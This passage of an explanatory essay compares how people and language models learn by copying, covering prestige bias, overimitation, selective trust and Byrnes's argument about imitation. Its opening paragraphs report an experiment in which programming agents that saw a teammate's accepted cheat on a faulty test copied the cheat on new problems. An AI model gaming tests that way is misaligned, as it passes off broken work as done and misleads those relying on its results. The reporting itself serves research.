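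This behaviour varies greatly between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and can't say which part of that model's training made the difference.

The influence was also mostly confined to the prompt. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The models' weights had not changed, so a new conversation began with the same tendencies as before. If developers later trained a model on such records, it would learn from demonstrations in which the cheats were labelled "accepted".

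## How copying by models differs from social learning in people

The programming agents in Vaid's experiments copied a working cheat from teammates who had no special standing. People copy their equals too, but a long line of research holds that they are selective about whom they follow and what they take up. (Psychologists call the person whom a learner copies a "model". Here that person is still the demonstrator, and "model" means an AI model.)

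### Prestige as a shortcut to skill

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) gives the best-known explanation of why people copy prestigious demonstrators. In this account, natural selection favoured people who could tell which of their neighbours were most successful and copy them. Copying somebody well takes long and close contact, so learners also evolved a tendency to flatter, help and defer to the people they had chosen, in return for access. Once many learners did this, a newcomer who couldn't yet tell a good hunter from a bad one could see whom others listened to and start by copying those people.

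The theory separates prestige from dominance, in which people defer because they fear force. Only freely given deference suggests that its recipient has something worth learning.

Skill can be hard to judge directly. *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review by Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), gives the example of hunting large, widely scattered animals, where the catch depends partly on luck. In such cases, prestige helps a learner choose whom to copy only if prestigious people tend to be more skilled, and the evidence for this is mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted his aim, the strength of his bow pull and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found no relationship between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants, although its measure of prestige partly reflected who held formal office.

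Much of this reasoning doesn't carry over to pretraining. A person has limited time and needs access to a demonstrator, so they benefit from choosing carefully whom to watch. A model in pretraining trains on every document its developers supply, and a famous author's page is no harder to reach than anybody else's. The model's capacity is limited, but experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that training allocates it to whatever most improves prediction. If models have a prestige bias, it probably has a different origin from prestige bias in people.

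### The effect of ten seconds of attention

*Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller et al., 2012) tested whether bystanders' attention to an adult is enough to influence whom young children copy. In theIStudy, 23 children aged about 3 or 4 watched a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways on opposite sides of a room. Two bystanders came in and watched one of the adults for 10 seconds, without showing approval. Further clips showed each adult alone, making opposite choices, such as whether to use blocks or balls with a new toy and whether to drink blue or yellow water. The children then faced the same choices.

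An adult's odds of being copied were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her as if they had ignored her. This sounds like a bigger effect than it is. If $p$ is the probability that a child follows the watched adult, the ratio compares $p/(1-p)$ with $(1-p)/p$, so

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2=2.37,\qquad p\approx 0.61$$

The children therefore followed the watched adult about 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.22 to 4.58. The effect appeared for the toy and for food and drink, but not when the adults gave different names to new objects.

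A second study, with 48 children, examined whether the effect spreads from one activity to another. Three bystanders watched one of two women as both used objects or as both ate and drank. The children followed the watched woman 69 per cent of the time in tests of the same activity, but 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance, in tests of the other activity.

Most of the children couldn't say whom the bystanders had watched. Only 22 picked one of the two women, and 12 of those 22 were right. The bystanders' attention seems to have influenced the children without deliberate reasoning about who was popular. Differences in skill probably don't explain this, because the researchers made the two women's activities look very similar. The training experiments on contradictory sources didn't separate the effect of attention from that of reliability in this way.

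Henrich and Gil-White predicted that prestigious people would be influential even outside their own field, as when a famous surgeon writes about diet. The second study is evidence against this, at least for small children. But Jiménez and Mesoudi also describe research in three Fijian villages, where people were more willing to learn about one activity, such as growing yams, from those they considered successful at others.

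Adults sometimes keep using prestige to decide what to copy even when they have better information. In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, described in Jiménez and Mesoudi's review, players designed virtual arrowheads by trial and error or by copying one of four other designs. They could see how long other players had looked at each design, and they copied the designs that had attracted more attention. In the last of three rounds, they could also see how well each design had scored. They used both kinds of information to a similar extent, although attention was unrelated to success in this game and they would have done better to ignore it. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the first two rounds may have trained them to rely on attention.

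### When the content matters more than the source

Prestige often has little effect when people can judge the material for themselves. In another study covered by the review, Acerbi and Tehrani asked people how much they liked various quotations. Attributing a quotation to a famous person such as Vincent van Gogh, rather than an invented one such as "Winston Perkins", made no significant difference. The best predictor of how much people liked a quotation was how much others had liked it with no name attached.

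Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, compared the effects of prestige and content in a single experiment. People listened to invented creation stories read in a high- or low-prestige regional accent, did an unrelated memory task and then retold the stories. Berl's dissertation *Prestige* (2019) reports that a prestigious accent improved recall only slightly, while information about social relationships, survival, unpleasant emotions or creatures that defy biology had a much larger effect. The review *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* concludes that content matters at least as much as the source and the circumstances of learning.

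The experiments show that prestige has a weak influence on whether people like or remember material such as quotations and stories. They don't rule out a stronger influence on copying skills, where learners depend on experts. The theory predicts that prestige should help when learners can't easily judge the content, as when someone is learning to fish.

Some language models favour the same kinds of content as people. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025) had an early version of ChatGPT retell stories from earlier studies of people. In five experiments, ChatGPT showed biases similar to those of the human participants. A model could acquire such biases just by imitating people's writing, because people have already decided which stories to repeat and which details to keep.

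### Trust in people who have been right before

Children can also judge a demonstrator by past performance. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* describes an experiment from 2004 in which Koenig and colleagues introduced children to two speakers. One named familiar objects correctly and the other got them wrong. The speakers then gave different names, "toma" and "mido", to an object the children had never seen. The children consistently chose the accurate speaker's word.

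By the age of four, children show this preference fairly reliably. They also prefer informants who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, although these traits have less to do with knowledge.

When preschoolers decide whom to believe, a speaker's past mistakes can outweigh their confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers heard a confident speaker and a hesitant one give different facts. With no other information, they accepted the confident speaker's version 58.8 per cent of the time. Another group had first heard the confident speaker make mistakes about four familiar animals while the hesitant one was right, and these children accepted the confident speaker's version only about 40 per cent of the time.

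Models trained on invented newspapers and random tags also learned to favour sources with a good record, but they learned it from thousands of examples, while children learned it from four animals. Once trained, a model can use a source's record much faster if the record is in the prompt, as Guan's river forecasts showed. Children therefore differ in speed more clearly from models in training than from models reading a prompt. Guan's other tests, with scientists and spiritual leaders, suggest that trained models and people can still weigh the same sources differently.

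### Copying a goal or copying every movement

A learner who has chosen a demonstrator still has to decide which parts of the demonstration to copy. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed infants a woman switching on a light box with her forehead while her hands were either free on the table or holding a blanket around herself. According to HealthDay's *Babies know when to use their heads*, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free later used their own heads to switch on the light, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

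Gergely and colleagues call this rational imitation. When the woman's hands were free, the infants may have assumed that using her head mattered. When her hands were busy, she had to use her head, but an infant with free hands could reach the same goal in the usual way.

A later replication casts doubt on this explanation. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* reports that when infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket, about 70 per cent copied the head movement even though the woman's hands were occupied. When her hands were free, infants copied much less if two red smiley faces were placed on the table. The blanket may therefore have distracted the infants in the original experiment, rather than given them a reason to choose another method.

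Older children often copy actions that have no purpose, which psychologists call overimitation. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) first taught children aged 3 to 5 to point out unnecessary steps when an adult opened familiar containers. The children then watched an adult take a toy out of an unfamiliar puzzle box, using both necessary and clearly unnecessary steps. Many still copied the unnecessary steps, even under time pressure or when told directly to leave them out. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result.

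Prestige doesn't clearly affect how often children copy pointless actions. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study by McGuigan in which five-year-olds copied more of these actions from their head teacher than from adults of lower rank. But the head teacher was also familiar to the children and had authority over them. Chudek, Baron and Birch later tested children aged 2 to 7 with unfamiliar adults, and varied whether bystanders had watched each adult and whether the adult had succeeded. The children copied pointless actions equally often from all the adults.

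Overimitation, in which children copy an adult's unnecessary actions, resembles the causal confusion of the driving network that learned to brake in response to a dashboard light. Lyons and colleagues attribute overimitation to a mistaken belief about how the box works, whereas the network has only learned to predict the driver's actions. Warnings can also fail with models. Slocum and colleagues found this when they labelled their training documents as false, but the similarity to children doesn't establish a common cause.

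### Byrnes's argument that people copy because they want to

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models and people copy in fundamentally different ways. This is part of a longer argument that future AI systems that learn mainly from reward, without imitating people, would be dangerous.

Byrnes argues that something in an AI system's training must explain why it produces an output that forms part of a skilful plan, because random outputs would almost never be skilful. For a language model, Byrnes thinks the explanation is nearly always that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances.

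Pretraining a model to predict "a" as the next letter directly makes it more likely to produce "a" in that context. By contrast, when a person watches somebody else, their brain predicts sights and sounds, but to act it has to send commands to its own muscles, and there is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands.

In Byrnes's view, motivation turns what people observe into what they do. People imitate because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it, and this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. For example, if you see someone queue and come away with ice cream, you learn how to get ice cream, but you will join the queue only if you want some or want to do what others are doing.

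Motivation can also work against copying in people. You become more likely to try skateboarding if somebody you admire takes it up, and less likely if somebody you despise does. A pretrained model copies text without any such motivation, because it just produces likely text.

Byrnes puts the share of a language model's competence that comes from imitation at 99 per cent, and illustrates this with "somewhat-made-up" probabilities of producing a difficult proof:

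| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reward training on checkable problems | 30% |

Byrnes measures progress in "bits of optimization", which means on a logarithmic scale. Pretraining's share of the total improvement is then

$$\frac{\log_{10} 10^{-3}-\log_{10} 10^{-50}}{\log_{10} 0.3-\log_{10} 10^{-50}}=\frac{47}{49.5}\approx 0.95$$

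Pretraining's share in the example is 95 per cent, which still supports the general point, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. A network with random weights can't write a sentence, so pretraining's share includes teaching it language as well as mathematics. In practical terms, the later stages raise the model's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to three in ten. If a proof were so unusual that its probability after pretraining was only $10^{-20}$, pretraining's share would fall to 61 per cent.

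Byrnes also argues that reward training changes the weights much less than pretraining does, because most of its computation goes into generating attempts. He acknowledges that models don't always generalise as people would, and that their training text includes fiction and raw data as well as ordinary human behaviour.

### Infants and reward training as objections

Infants seem to absorb a great deal before they could have any reason to want to. By about their first birthday, they act as though hidden objects still exist, and nobody thinks they learned this to be like their parents. If children absorb parts of their culture in the same way, human learning is closer to pretraining than Byrnes suggests.

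Byrnes accepts that people learn how the world works by prediction, without needing a reward, but his claim is about what they then choose to do. Expectations about hidden objects are a doubtful example of cultural learning, because newly hatched chicks appear to have the same expectations without being taught them.

The infants who pressed the light box with their foreheads are a harder case, since they copied an action. Byrnes could reply that they wanted to switch on the light or to do as the woman did. But because he allows unconscious motives, it is hard to imagine any imitation by an infant that would contradict him. Watching children can't settle the question by itself, so researchers would need to find out whether imitation still happens when the brain's reward signals play no part in it.

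It is also unclear how admiration leads to copying. In an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes suggested that positive feelings about an admired person could spread to that person's activities. He withdrew this idea in May 2025, reasoning that a learner would eventually distinguish the thought of the admired person skateboarding from that of skateboarding themselves. He still thinks that people have an innate drive for approval, which can make them copy those whose approval they value. This uncertainty affects his account of how people copy more than his contrast between human copying and pretraining.

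Another objection is that reward training now shapes language models more than it used to, so imitation explains less of what they do. Byrnes anticipated this and wrote that his estimate might stop being true if such training grew enough. Nobody has measured how much of a leading model's behaviour comes from imitation. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, reward training led models to use one of several formats almost exclusively, which shows how much it can matter even when it mostly selects among copied behaviours.

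Reward training makes models more like people in one respect, because a model's behaviour then depends on what earned a reward. But the usual rewards are for correct or well-liked answers, so they reinforce what works rather than resemblance to an admired person.

### People and models learning the same facts

Very few studies have given people and models the same material to learn. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland did so with an invented ranking of how well Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents played chess. Their 72 participants judged statements such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" as true or false, and were told the right answer each time. Every statement compared two people who were next to each other in the ranking, and the names in each pair always came in the same order.

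The test then covered every pair in both orders. Some questions reversed a statement from the learning stage. For example, people who had learned that Lincoln was better than Einstein had to judge whether Einstein was better than Lincoln. Other questions required people to combine several facts. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models with 67 to 70 billion weights on the same statements.

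People needed about 10 repetitions to get more than 90 per cent of the practice statements right, and the fine-tuned models needed 35. The models eventually learned these statements perfectly, but they did no better than chance when the names were reversed. Over the whole test, people scored 90.4 per cent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 85.8 per cent when it put Presley first. The models scored 78.5 and 72.8 per cent respectively.

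Of the 54 people included in the analysis, 37 reported keeping the whole ranking in mind during the test, although nobody had asked them to. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others. When Han and McClelland put a complete ranking into the prompt of one of the models, it answered every question correctly. The model could therefore use a ranking, but fine-tuning on separate statements had not led it to form one.

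The models learned the practice statements fastest when the statements and answers were in the prompt. They passed 90 per cent accuracy within two repetitions, sooner than people did. But their answers to some questions that required combining facts depended on whether the ranking matched expectations, even when they could reason in writing first.

Han and McClelland excluded the 18 participants who hadn't learned the practice statements well enough, which favours people in the comparison. The number of repetitions a model needs also depends on the training settings. Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations affected the models more than they affected people, but the fine-tuning experiment provides only weak evidence for this. An unexpected ranking lowered people's scores by 4.6 points and the fine-tuned models' scores by 5.8. Only the models' drop was statistically significant,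 and there were many more training runs than people.

The models trained on a handful of short sentences repeated word for word, so the results may not apply to richer training data. The experiment also had no demonstrators to choose between. It compared how people and models store and use new facts, which is only one part of social learning.

### Passing on knowledge and finding it

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe large language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already discovered. Children also learn from others, but they try things out for themselves to see what causes what.

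In one test, the task was to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler looks more like the right kind of tool, but a teapot works because its base is round. Children and adults usually chose the object that would work, while the models of the time did so less reliably.

This view fits pretraining better than current training as a whole, because reward training can lead a model to solutions that nobody demonstrated. But developers still decide which problems the model tries and what counts as success, whereas children often choose what to explore.

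### Where the differences are measured and where they are argued

The studies of children measure whom they follow, but no experiment has directly compared a child's motives with a model's. The evidence for the main differences therefore varies a good deal:

| | People | Language models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting sources | Learners choose whom to follow | Developers choose the text, and reward training selects among the results | Measured in children; part of the training method in models |
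| Motive | A wish to reach a goal or gain approval | None needed in pretraining | Argued by Byrnes |
| Disliked demonstrators | Learners may do the opposite | Pretraining makes the behaviour more likely in similar contexts | Argued for people; mathematical for models |
| Inferring goals | Infants may drop unnecessary steps, but older children often copy them | Models can represent an author's aims, but may also copy a symptom | Measured, though the infant result is disputed |
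| Own results | People rely more on others after doing badly | Used in reward training but not in pretraining | Measured in one exploratory analysis; part of the training method in models |
| Examples needed | About 10 repetitions | About 35 in fine-tuning, 2 in a prompt | Measured on one task |

The first difference is smaller for finished models than for base models. People can observe a behaviour without adopting it, so a child may know how a disliked classmate talks but never talk that way. A finished model can likewise write like a careless forum user but normally doesn't. However, the child chooses which behaviours to adopt, while developers largely determine this for the model through the demonstrations and rewards they use after pretraining.

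The mathematics is clearest for disliked demonstrators. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights, and suppose that training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on a passage $y$ in a context $x$. The log-probability of the passage then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\approx \eta\,s\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2$$

In pretraining, $s$ is always 1, so the step can't make the passage less likely, whoever wrote it. Training a model to do the opposite of what a despised demonstrator does would require a negative $s$. Simple forms of reward training use negative values, but they apply them to the model's own below-average attempts.

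A model can still learn to reject a behaviour by imitating people who condemn it. Telling a model who endorses a claim can also make it less likely to accept the claim, as happened with some models when the endorser was a first-year medical student. But none of the training experiments tested whether a model avoids a behaviour because a disliked person demonstrated it. The evidence that people do this is also thin, since Byrnes offers the skateboarder as a familiar example, not an experimental result.

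People can adjust how much they copy as they go along. In the arrowhead game, players relied more on other players' prestige and success after their own last three attempts had gone badly. In pretraining, by contrast, a model trains on the next document in the same way however useful the previous ones were. Reward training does respond to results, but it normally stops before people use the model.
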